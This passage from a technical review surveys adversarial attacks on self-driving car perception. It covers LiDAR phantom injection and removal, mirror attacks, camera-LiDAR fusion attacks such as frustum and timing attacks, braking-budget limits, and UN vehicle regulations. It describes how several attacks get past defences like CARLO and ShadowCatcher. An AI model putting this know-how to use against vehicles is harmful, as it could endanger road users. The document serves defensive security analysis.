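The removal rates count only frames in which the simulated device fired, so a rate of 100% does not mean that a vehicle disappeared for the whole 3.2 seconds. The strict IoU threshold also makes injection look weaker and removal look stronger. A detection box slightly off target counts as a failed injection or a successful removal, although a planner would probably brake for it in both cases.

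### Why good detectors accept phantoms

Detectors that were better at resisting removal attacks, which hide real vehicles, tended to be worse at resisting injection attacks, which create phantom ones. Zhang and colleagues ranked all nine detectors on both and found a strong negative relationship (R² = 0.87). A robustness requirement therefore needs separate limits for hidden and phantom vehicles, because a combined score could mask a serious weakness against one type of attack.

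Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data are often more vulnerable to phantoms. Their results also fit a narrower explanation, that using several frames makes a detector more vulnerable. DSVT, which uses a single frame, is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but it accepted 37% of the phantoms in the hardest setting and MSF-8f accepted 54%. The four detectors that use several frames have the four highest rates. Three of them start from boxes proposed by the fourth, CenterPoint-4f, so they may share its weakness. Accuracy seems to matter more when the phantom moves with the car. In the hardest version of that test, CenterPoint accepted 10% of the phantoms and DSVT 28%, although both use a single frame.

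Detectors that combine several LiDAR frames rely most on the latest one, so the earlier frames offer little protection during an attack, but detection recovers quickly once the attack ends. In a 40-degree removal attack, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the targets after one attacked frame and about 90% after four. After one clean frame, the miss rate fell to about 15%, even though the three older frames still lacked the target's points.

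Zhang and colleagues blame detectors' vulnerability to injection attacks on a common training method, ground-truth sampling. Most of a LiDAR scan shows road, buildings and vegetation, so developers copy labelled cars from other scans and paste their points into the training scene. The extra cars usually make the detector more accurate. However, a pasted car may stand behind a wall or lack the gap that a real car leaves in the points behind it. The detector learns to report it anyway, and an attacker who injects a fake car needs the detector to do the same.

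To investigate, the researchers added a memory module to PHiM. The module estimates which parts of the scene should contain objects and filters the points before detection. It slightly reduced the success of removal attacks but increased the share of phantoms accepted. Zhang and colleagues put the increase at about three percentage points, though their six results average 2.4 and range from a decrease of 0.6 to an increase of 5.7. They argue that errors building up over time are unlikely to explain the increase, because the attack affects a single frame and the module acts before detection. They see this as support for the training explanation.

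This evidence is indirect and has other possible explanations, so the claim is plausible but unproven. The module also raised PHiM's mAP on clean data from 49.0 to 54.3. Because the phantoms consist of points from real vehicles, a model that gets better at recognising cars may accept more phantoms regardless of how it was trained. The module's memory also links different parts of the same scan, so it cannot detect that a vehicle was absent a moment earlier. Training the same detector with and without ground-truth sampling would test the claim directly, but neither the main paper nor its appendices report such a test.

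ATLAS is also a simulation. It assumes that an attacker can accurately reproduce a recorded vehicle's points, which would be difficult with a laser aimed at a moving car. Zhang and colleagues say their ranking of the detectors still needs to be confirmed in tests with real attack hardware.

### Voxels, pillars and anchors

A detector's internal design also affects which changes to the points do the most damage. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) compares two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones. PointPillars adjusts boxes of preset sizes, called anchors, to fit objects. The other three work without anchors, for example by finding an object's centre and then estimating its size. The table shows how much of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes under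 three digital attacks.

| Detector | Grid | Anchors | Points added | Points shifted | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | Yes | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | No | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | No | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | No | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

The two voxel detectors were robust to added points but vulnerable to shifted ones. On the Waymo data, shifting points reduced their average precision for cars by about 90%, compared with less than 20% for the pillar detectors. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that voxel detectors rely too much on the fine detail of familiar shapes. A pillar summarises a vertical column of points, so small shifts matter less, but added points can distort the summary. PointPillars keeps only the highest value of each feature in a column, which may let a single false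 point dominate. PillarNeSt also uses the average, and its average precision fell much less when the attack added points.

Chandorkar and colleagues also conclude that detectors without anchors are less robust, but their results do not support this as a general rule. PointPillars, the only detector with anchors in the comparison, had the largest single loss in the table. PillarNeSt has no anchors, yet it lost far less than the voxel detectors when points moved. The four detectors also differ in several other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of anchors.

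The three attacks in the table are white-box attacks that change the data directly. Someone at the roadside cannot easily move each point on a car separately, so the percentages show weaknesses in the detectors but do not predict how often a real attack would succeed. The study's only black-box attack had almost no effect, with losses typically below 2.6%. It made small, concealed changes, so this result is weak evidence about the large phantoms in ATLAS. When points were shifted, the detectors were about as vulnerable for objects within 20 metres as for distant ones.

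Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari took a simpler approach, because a detector's failure against a highly optimised attack might only show that the attack was strong. Their method, Hi-ALPS, applies increasingly targeted changes to a quarter or half of an object's points, without using information about the detector. Level 1 moves random points slightly in random directions. Level 2 moves random points towards the object's centre, and level 3 does the same to the outermost points. Level 4 adds or deletes points at random, and level 5 adds or deletes them at the object's outer edge.

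None of the six older detectors tested on KITTI was robust beyond level 1. With half of the points changed, they kept about 75% of their normal mAP at level 2 and less than 50% at level 5. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, which use the exact positions of points and refine their boxes in a second step, tended to keep the largest share of their mAP. Part-A² had the highest mAP on clean data, but attacks against it tended to succeed most often.

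Higher levels are not consistently harder for the detectors. With only a quarter of the points changed, Part-A² did better after level 3, and PointRCNN, PointPillars and VoxSeT did better at level 5 than at level 4. The jump between levels 1 and 2 is partly due to how far the points move. Level 1 moves a point by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 5 centimetres for a car, while level 2 can move it all the way to the centre. An attacker can make these changes without knowing the detector's weights, so the results show that keeping the weights secret is not enough.

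### Mirrors and MirrorGuard

Fingerprinting does not stop mirror attacks, because all the light comes from the car's own sensor. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a real vehicle, which braked for a phantom obstacle. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, the materials cost tens of dollars, and a mirror can hide real obstacles as well as add false ones.

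MirrorGuard is a defence against phantom objects that mirrors create in LiDAR scans. It looks for flat, upright surfaces and checks the points that seem to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the sensor cannot have measured those points directly. Phantoms are also dim because the light hits the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects 40% of the light each time, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the usual echo returns. When the pattern appears in enough scans, MirrorGuard deletes the phantom's points before they reach the detector.

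Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings of the original attack, made at about 8 km/h. It removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. Two defences against laser injection missed all 191 phantoms in the researchers' tests. Three of MirrorGuard's designers also worked on the original attack, and all nine recordings come from the same site, so an independent test elsewhere would be valuable.

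The recordings also show why a robust detector is not enough. CenterPoint labelled the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans at Autoware's usual confidence threshold, but Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, however the detector classifies it. With the largest mirror, the phantom blocked the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard and in one with it. In CARLA, the car stopped in all 20 attacked drives without MirrorGuard and in none of 20 with it. When a second car followed, it crashed into the first in all five attacked drives without MirrorGuard and in none of five with it.

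MirrorGuard handles only phantoms from stationary flat mirrors and does not detect real objects that a mirror has hidden. Brighter phantoms are harder to remove. At about twice the recorded brightness, the filter removed 82% of their points in simulation, though the simulated car still did not stop for them. MirrorGuard also needs several scans to confirm a phantom. In the simulated drives, suspicious points took 0.73 seconds to reach Autoware, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about six metres. This could delay the planner's response to a real pedestrian in the same direction. When a pedestrian stood next to the phantom, the filter deleted up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points.

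A Level 5 car would also pass glass buildings and wet roads, which create reflections without an attacker. MirrorGuard deleted nothing from the car's path in two ordinary city recordings, one of which may have included the row of shopfronts that Bouferroum and colleagues mention. They have not tested glass façades or wet roads specifically. Glass is a particular concern because it can let the laser through, so a person behind a bus shelter window could return dim points from behind a flat surface, much as a phantom does.

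## Combining camera and LiDAR

Most attacks on a camera or LiDAR affect only that sensor, so a car with both can use one to correct the other. How much this helps depends on how the software combines their data and whether an attacker can fool both at once.

### Early and late fusion

Early fusion combines the data before any detector has decided what is there. The software uses a calibration matrix, which describes the LiDAR's position and angle relative to the camera, to work out where each LiDAR point falls in the image. It extracts features from the image and from the points, joins them, and passes the result to a network that outputs boxes. Khan and colleagues write the joined features as

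F = [φ_img(I); φ_pc(T · P)]

where I is the image, P is the point cloud, T is the calibration matrix, and the two φ functions extract the features. The network learns during training how much to rely on each sensor, so no engineer sets that balance directly.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and compares the finished boxes. The software projects each 3D LiDAR box b_L onto the image and matches it to a camera box b_C if

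IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. For example, both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 80 high, but the camera box lies 20 pixels further right. They share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 9,600, so the IoU is 0.67 and they match at a threshold of 0.5. Another rule decides what happens to boxes without a match. Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, use hand-written fusion rules, according to Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Such rules are easier to debug than a neural network, and engineers can replace one detector without retraining the other.

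Some detectors use the sensors in sequence. One network draws a 2D box around a vehicle in the camera image, and a second network fits a 3D box to the LiDAR points that lie in the direction of the 2D box.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose an attack makes each sensor's detector miss a car with probability 0.1, and another attack makes each report a phantom at a particular spot with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, the fusion rule has these effects:

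| Rule | Real car missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Accept a box from either sensor | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 |
| Require a box from both | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |

A system that accepts a detection from either the camera or the LiDAR misses one-tenth as many cars as one sensor alone, but makes nearly twice as many false detections. Requiring both sensors to agree eliminates almost all false detections, but lets an attacker hide a car by fooling only one sensor.

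The miss rate of 0.01 depends on independence. In general,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses)

If the camera and LiDAR each miss 10% of cars and their errors are independent, they both miss the same car 1% of the time. But if one object fools both sensors, so that LiDAR misses 90% of the cars the camera misses, the joint miss rate is 9% and adding LiDAR hardly helps. A developer who tested the sensors separately and multiplied their miss rates would still get 1%.

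### An object that fools both sensors

Cao and colleagues tried to disprove the assumption that at least one sensor stays reliable. They changed an object's shape, because shape affects both the LiDAR points and the shading in the camera image. They took digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's ride-in toy car, and moved points on the surface of each by a few centimetres until the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the object. The attack required full knowledge of both detectors.

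The researchers inserted the objects into 100 KITTI scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, and counted a success only when both detectors missed. When both miss, a rule that combines only their final boxes cannot recover the object. Success rates ranged from 91% to 100% across four combinations of detectors. Random dents of similar size hid the cone from both detectors in only 8% of scenes, so the optimised shape caused most of the effect. A toy car designed for one combination also fooled the others about 75% of the time, though many of these combinations shared a camera or LiDAR model.

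In the physical tests, the researchers drove a LiDAR-equipped vehicle around a full-size printed cube. An Apollo LiDAR model missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames, compared with 15 of 99 for an ordinary cube. They tested both sensors together only on a cone at about one-seventh scale, using a phone camera. Both detectors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, all equivalent to about 3 metres away at full scale. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and never hit the ordinary one.

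These results show that camera and LiDAR errors can coincide almost completely, but not that the method could hide a full-size car. Cao and colleagues avoided large objects because those are harder to print, and the toy car was the hardest of the three objects to hide. They also did not test fusion by neural networks. Adding radar would give the attacker another sensor to fool, but changing an object's shape can affect radar echoes too. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that used objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together.

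Attackers can also tamper with the sensors themselves. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented an attack that puts tape over a camera or LiDAR sensor.

### Phantoms in line with a real car

An attacker may be able to fool a fusion system by altering only the LiDAR data. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first added phantom cars to KITTI point clouds without regard to the camera image. Three of the four fusion detectors they tested this way generally accepted fewer than 5% of the phantoms. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

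This is the best evidence for fusion as a defence, but it does not hold for every detector. In the ATLAS benchmark, LoGoNet used both camera images and LiDAR, yet it accepted 37% of the phantoms in the hardest setting, no fewer than the single-frame detectors that used only LiDAR. Phantom size may explain part of the difference, since ATLAS phantoms had up to 1,000 points and Hallyburton and colleagues' had at most 200. A network that learns to combine features may also accept a strong LiDAR signal without support from the camera.

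Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. A single camera image shows an object's direction but not directly its distance, so the false points seem to match the car in the image. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a bounding box in the camera image covers.

The late-fusion rule has the same weakness. A car that moves back from distance r to distance s looks r/s times as wide and as high. If the smaller box lies inside the larger one, their IoU is (r/s)². With a threshold of 0.5 and a real car 25 metres away, the rule would match the camera box to a phantom of the same size anywhere between about 18 and 35 metres.

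Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million frustum attacks on seven detectors, four of which used fusion. For nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one tested combination of point count and distance produced a phantom. At 35 metres, a suitable combination also made all the detectors except EPNet miss about half of the real cars. In one example, 20 false points made the detector place a real car at the wrong distance, even though the car itself had 238 points. These figures count the best of many attempts on each car, so they overstate the success rate of a single attempt.

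A tracker does not necessarily stop the attack. In one case study, the researchers moved the false points back a little in each of five frames, and the tracker accepted the change. After one second, the car ahead seemed to be accelerating away even though it was keeping its distance, which could make the following car speed up. In a simulation with Apollo, a phantom in front of a real car triggered emergency braking.

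The physical evidence is weaker. Hallyburton and colleagues showed that a laser can place points in line with a parked or moving car, but they kept the laser and the attacked sensor still. Sato and colleagues later built equipment that can follow a moving car's sensor, so aiming is less of an obstacle to attackers than it was in 2021.

### False timing

Fusion also assumes that the image and the point cloud show the same moment. The software pairs them by their timestamps, so an attacker who delays one stream, or gives old data a new timestamp, can make it combine two different scenes without altering any image or point. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, call this attack DejaVu. They delayed data in KITTI and nuScenes and measured two fusion detectors' average precision for cars:

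| Detector and dataset | No delay | Camera one frame late | LiDAR one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

Both detectors relied mainly on LiDAR, so an up-to-date camera image did little to correct an old point cloud. By contrast, a three-frame camera delay cut a tracking model's accuracy from 82.1 to 22.1, while LiDAR delays had little effect on it.

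Average precision can fall even when the detector still finds the cars. KITTI's LiDAR records about ten frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between frames. If that shifts the box around a 4-metre car by 1.4 metres, its IoU drops to 0.48, which counts as an error at a threshold of 0.7 even though a planner might still brake for the box. The BEVFusion result is harder to interpret, because its score stayed at 30.5 when the LiDAR delay grew from one frame to five. Older data should normally lower the score further, and Shahriar and colleagues do not explain why it did not.

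They also fed old LiDAR data to Autoware in a simulator. In one scenario, the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These are single examples without success rates, and the researchers did not test a real vehicle. The attack also requires access to the car's internal network, which someone at the roadside would not normally have. However, clock errors and network congestion can delay data without an attacker, so a Level 5 car has to cope with some misalignment.

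### Matching phantoms in both sensors

Only seven of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey attack fusion systems, and several of those manipulate just one sensor. Researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new single-sensor attack without testing whether it works. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the effort of synchronising attacks on several sensors and to a belief that redundancy alone makes a system secure.

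They propose a combined attack in which an infrared projection creates a false pedestrian in the camera image while spoofed LiDAR points appear in the same place. They only simulated the attack, by pasting pictures of pedestrians into KITTI images and adding matching points to the LiDAR data. In their published example, the false pedestrian has a confidence of 0.74 and a real car has 0.43, but they give no success rate.

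The example is also weak evidence about fusion because the false image may not have affected the detection. Khan and colleagues describe the detector as a PointPillars fusion model, but the standard PointPillars uses only LiDAR. Real projections would also have to pass through camera filters that block infrared light, and would weaken with distance.

### What consistency checks catch and miss

A consistency check tests whether the sensors contradict each other. For each attack, the table shows what a simple comparison of camera and LiDAR bounding boxes should reveal if the attack works as intended.

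| Attack | Boxes reported | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern hides a van from the camera | LiDAR only | Yes |
| Laser adds a phantom on empty road | LiDAR only | Yes |
| Laser removes a van's points | Camera only | Yes |
| Roadside screen shows a false vehicle | Camera only | Yes |
| False points in line with a real car | Both, overlapping in the image | Only if it also compares distances |
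| Object is shaped to fool both sensors | Neither | No |
| Matching phantoms appear in both sensors | Both | No |
| Old LiDAR data carries a new timestamp | Often both, slightly out of place | Only if the shift is large |

Even when the check finds a conflict, it may not show which sensor is wrong. A LiDAR box without a matching camera box could be a van hidden from the camera or a laser phantom. Ignoring a real van could cause a crash, and braking for a phantom would be unnecessary.

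Comparing stereo camera distances with LiDAR distances could expose some frustum attacks. With the stereo cameras from the earlier example (a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 0.3 metres between the cameras), a car at 25 metres has a disparity of 12 pixels, and one at 32 metres has 9.4. Stereo software could measure that difference in good conditions, though a repeating pattern on the car might prevent this. LIFE, a defence that uses stereo cameras, compares distances only at a limited set of image points, so false points can fall between them. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, but its designers acknowledge that it can miss false points behind or very near real objects.

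Other checks look for physically impossible LiDAR data. Sun and colleagues' CARLO rejects a box if too many laser beams seem to pass through it. In Hallyburton and colleagues' tests, 92% to 100% of otherwise successful frustum attacks passed this check. An attacker could also make CARLO reject a real car by adding points behind it. At 50 metres, this worked in more than 40% of attempts. ShadowCatcher looks for the gap that a solid object leaves in the points behind it. With the four fusion detectors, it missed 58% to 91% of frustum attacks and rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild both defences without the original code, so the originals might perform differently.

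Timing attacks need a different kind of check, because a replayed scan is a genuine recording in which objects move plausibly. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a replayed scan would therefore get past PhyScout, which looks for conflicts between sensors, and PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its class. They propose cryptographically signed timestamps, counters that reveal repeated frames, and comparisons with the car's own measured motion, but have not tested these defences.

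An object that fools both the camera and LiDAR detectors still leaves points in the LiDAR data. A planner like Autoware's, which stops for any obstacle in its path, might therefore avoid hitting Cao and colleagues' cone, but it would also stop for phantom obstacles created by mirrors.

### The requirement on fusion rules

A Level 5 fusion rule has to meet the limits for both missed and phantom vehicles under attacks on the camera, the LiDAR, and both at once. Testers should measure how often both detectors miss the same attacked vehicle instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. They should also place phantoms in line with real cars and delay each sensor's data.

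The fusion rule should match boxes by both distance and image position, and it should not combine data whose age the software cannot verify. An attack on one sensor alone should never remove a vehicle that the other still detects. When the sensors disagree, the car should slow down or leave more space while it gathers more frames, and brake harder if the possible vehicle is too close for it to wait.

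## How many missed frames lead to a collision, and what vehicle rules require

A detector that misses a van in one frame usually finds it in the next, a tenth of a second later, with little effect on how the car drives. If the detector misses the van for three seconds, the car may hit it. The number of frames the detector can miss without a collision depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance at which the van first becomes detectable, so engineers can calculate a limit before they test any detector. The main vehicle rules set no such limit, though several require the manufacturer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

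### The braking budget

A car's stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between a detection and the moment the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. If a stopped van first comes into view at distance S and the sensors record f frames per second, the car can lose

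N = f × (S − d) / v

frames, rounded down, and still stop in time.

Suppose a car processes 10 frames per second and brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it needs 20.2 metres to stop. If the van comes into view at 60 metres, the car has 39.8 metres to spare, which it covers in 2.86 seconds, so it can miss 28 frames. At 100 km/h, the stopping distance is 72.6 metres, and the car can miss only 9 frames even if the van comes into view at 100 metres.

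These figures are for a straight, level road, with a correct distance estimate and no room to swerve. The car would have less time if the van were oncoming and more if it were moving in the same direction. If the detection comes six frames too late, the car still slows down before impact, hitting the van at about 34 km/h in the first example and 47 km/h in the second.

The table adds a wet road, with an assumed deceleration of 4 m/s², and a tracker that confirms an object only after four detections in a row.

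| Speed | Van visible from | Road | Stopping distance | Frames the car can lose | Frames it can lose with the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 60 m | Dry | 20.2 m | 28 | 25 |
| 50 km/h | 60 m | Wet | 28.3 m | 22 | 19 |
| 100 km/h | 100 m | Dry | 72.6 m | 9 | 6 |
| 100 km/h | 100 m | Wet | 104.8 m | Collision unavoidable | Collision unavoidable |

In the last row, even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision, because the car needs more road to stop than it can see. If it slowed to 85 km/h, and without the tracker's delay, it could again miss 9 frames and still stop in time. The planner's choice of speed therefore determines how robust the detector has to be.

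Trackers can help prevent a collision by keeping a confirmed object on the planner's list after the detector starts missing it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of three trackers. Apollo confirms an object after 4 detections in a row and drops it after 6 misses in a row. Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5, and a tracker from a research paper uses 4 and 40. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, a car travels about 8 metres in 6 frames and 56 metres in 40. With the 40-frame setting, a van confirmed at 60 metres would stay on the list until the car was about 4 metres away, so the car would brake even if the detector never detected the van again.

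The tracker's memory does not help if the attack hides the van from the moment it comes into view, because there are no earlier detections to use. Memory is also less reliable for moving vehicles, because the tracker predicts a hidden vehicle's position from its last known speed, and the prediction fails if the vehicle brakes. The attacks in the ATLAS benchmark last 3.2 seconds, or 32 frames, which is longer than any tolerance in the table.

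### Braking for a phantom

A detector can also make the opposite error and report a van on an empty road. The car may then brake and be hit from behind, so the limit on false detections depends on how closely other drivers follow.

Suppose the automated car brakes at a for T seconds because of a phantom. The driver behind reacts after r seconds and then brakes equally hard for the same length of time. The second car makes the same change of speed r seconds later, so the gap between them shrinks by

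a × T × r

With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 9 metres for every second of braking. At 50 km/h, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 13.9 metres, which closes in about 1.5 seconds, or 15 frames at 10 frames per second. At 100 km/h, a one-second gap is 27.8 metres and closes in about 30 frames. Halving the gap halves the number of frames. In MirrorGuard's simulated drives without the defence, the following car hit the car in front every time.

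A long tracker memory makes this error worse. If a phantom appears for only four frames, a tracker with a 6-frame memory keeps it on the planner's list for about 0.6 seconds, and the following driver loses 5.4 metres of gap. A 40-frame memory protects best when the detector misses a real van, but it keeps the phantom on the list for 4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h needs only 2.3 seconds of hard braking to stop, so a brief phantom can cause an emergency stop.

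Gentler braking reduces the harm. At 2 m/s², the driver behind loses 3 metres per second of braking instead of 9. A car whose sensors disagree should therefore slow down gently at first, if it has frames to spare.

### Why a per-frame score is a poor requirement

Researchers usually report how often an attack hides an object in individual frames. Whether the car crashes depends on how long the misses last, where they happen and what the tracker does with the remaining detections.

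Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of hiding a van in each frame, independently of the other frames. In the dry 50 km/h example, the car has 29 frames in which a detection would still come in time. If the planner reacts to a single detection, the car fails only when the detector misses all 29, which has a probability of 0.7²⁹, or about 3 in 100,000. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, the same 70% per-frame rate keeps it from confirming the van in time in about 86% of approaches.

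Real frames are not independent, because the same pattern at almost the same angle usually has almost the same effect. Misses therefore come in longer runs than this calculation assumes. A few misses just before the braking point can determine whether the vehicle stops in time, but an average over all distances gives them the same weight as misses at much greater distances, which may do no harm.

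### Attacks on a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks with high per-frame scores make a car break traffic rules. They studied stop signs, which researchers have attacked more often than vehicles. They tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN). They printed full-size signs and filmed them along a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per measurement.

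The researchers simulated the driving in SVL. As the car approached a stop sign, they randomly deleted detections at the rates they had measured on the road. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers ran each combination ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, with an average of about 45%, but none made the car run the sign at a speed where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one. For example, one attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 53% of frames but failed because it did so mostly from far away. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached its braking point.

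The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances that affect braking. The share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose from zero to about 70% on average. At 25 mph, the original attack on YOLOv2 had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames without causing a violation. The redesigned attack on YOLOv3 hid it in 70.4% of frames and caused violations in 4 of 10 runs at the same speed, and in all 10 at 30 mph. The detectors differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that attacks with similar per-frame success rates can cause very different numbers of violations.

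Violations became more common as speed increased, as the braking formula predicts. Against YOLOv5, the redesigned attack caused violations in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A version with a further adjustment caused violations in only 10% of runs at 25 mph.

Wang and colleagues also tested the three trackers' settings with decelerations of 3.4 and 6.0 m/s². At 35 mph, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in an average of about 98% of runs across these settings, compared with 18% for the original attack. With an average that high, none of the settings, including the 40-frame memory, can have given much protection. The attack hid the sign in around 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, so the tracker probably never had enough consecutive detections to start following the sign.

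An older attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned pattern did so in 82%. The lack of violations with the original stop-sign attacks therefore does not show that attacks that hide vehicles are harmless, and the study did not test any. A van is larger than a sign and visible from further away, so an attacker would probably have to hide it for longer. The random deletions also underestimate how often misses occur in consecutive frames, and ten runs without a violation cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

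Few researchers measure how attacks affect the whole vehicle. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) began with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 highly relevant papers. They cite Salay and colleagues, who found no established link between safety requirements for the whole vehicle and performance guarantees for its perception.

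### From the budget to a perception specification

No detector could meet a requirement never to miss a frame, because even normal sensor noise changes its output. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts*. They shifted points in KITTI recordings by less than 2 centimetres, which is within the accuracy that LiDAR manufacturers state for their sensors. They tested five LiDAR detectors from different sources, including Apollo's, with the same kinds of small change.

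The number of detected obstacles changed by up to 17.5%, and larger, more targeted alterations raised this to 23.5%. Pham and colleagues then passed the altered detections to models that predict where other road users will go. These models were robust to most of the changes, but some small shifts caused large errors in the predicted paths. Retraining the detectors on the altered data made them more robust.

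A change in the number of obstacles does not show whether the car is in danger. One missing box could be a parked car behind a hedge or the van directly ahead. A perception specification avoids this problem by stating what the planner needs to know and when. For a vehicle in the car's path, it could require

longest run of missed frames ≤ N − (H − 1)

where N is the braking limit and H is the number of consecutive detections that the tracker needs. This form applies to a van that the detector misses from first sight. Once the tracker has confirmed the van, the test should follow the tracker's output instead, because its memory may cover a gap.

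The specification also needs a limit on distance errors, because a car brakes later when a van seems further away than it is, just as it does when it misses frames. In the worst error that He and colleagues measured with a scratched lens, a vehicle appeared about six metres too far away, which is about how far a car travels at 50 km/h during four missed frames. For phantoms, the limit should be the longest braking that a following driver can tolerate.

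A developer would calculate these limits separately for different speeds, road surfaces and viewing distances. Level 5 makes this harder because the developer cannot exclude wet motorways or blind bends, but the car can slow down until its detector meets the limit.

### UN Regulation 155

The main binding rule on deliberate interference with vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity. In the EU, it has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them and test their countermeasures. Manufacturers largely choose their own tests, and the regulation sets no numerical pass mark.

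An annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider. One example is manipulating a sensor's measurements, such as by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. The manufacturer must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list.

It is less clear whether the regulation covers a printed pattern on somebody else's van. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A laser that falsifies a LiDAR measurement fits that definition fairly well. The pattern does not touch any component of the automated car, so a manufacturer could classify the missed van as an ordinary detection failure. An approval authority would still have good reason to ask about both the laser and the pattern, because the annex includes false sensor measurements.

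The regulation also does not define how manufacturers should manage risks from companies that operate driverless services, although it requires them to manage risks from suppliers. The United Kingdom pointed this out in an April 2026 presentation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), and warned that a cyberattack on an operator could lead to unauthorised requests being sent to its vehicles.

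### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to CTV News, the forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States and China belong to the other, from 1998. GlobalAutoRegs identifies the two texts as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

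Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement have objected. An official of the UN working group told AFP that he expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is free from unreasonable risk.

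The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft in more detail. Manufacturers must combine track tests, road tests and simulation, and show that the simulation is credible. Authorities can demand audits, demonstrations or extra tests. Manufacturers must also define the operational design domain. After sale, they must investigate and report safety-relevant events, which could reveal a successful attack, but only after it has happened.

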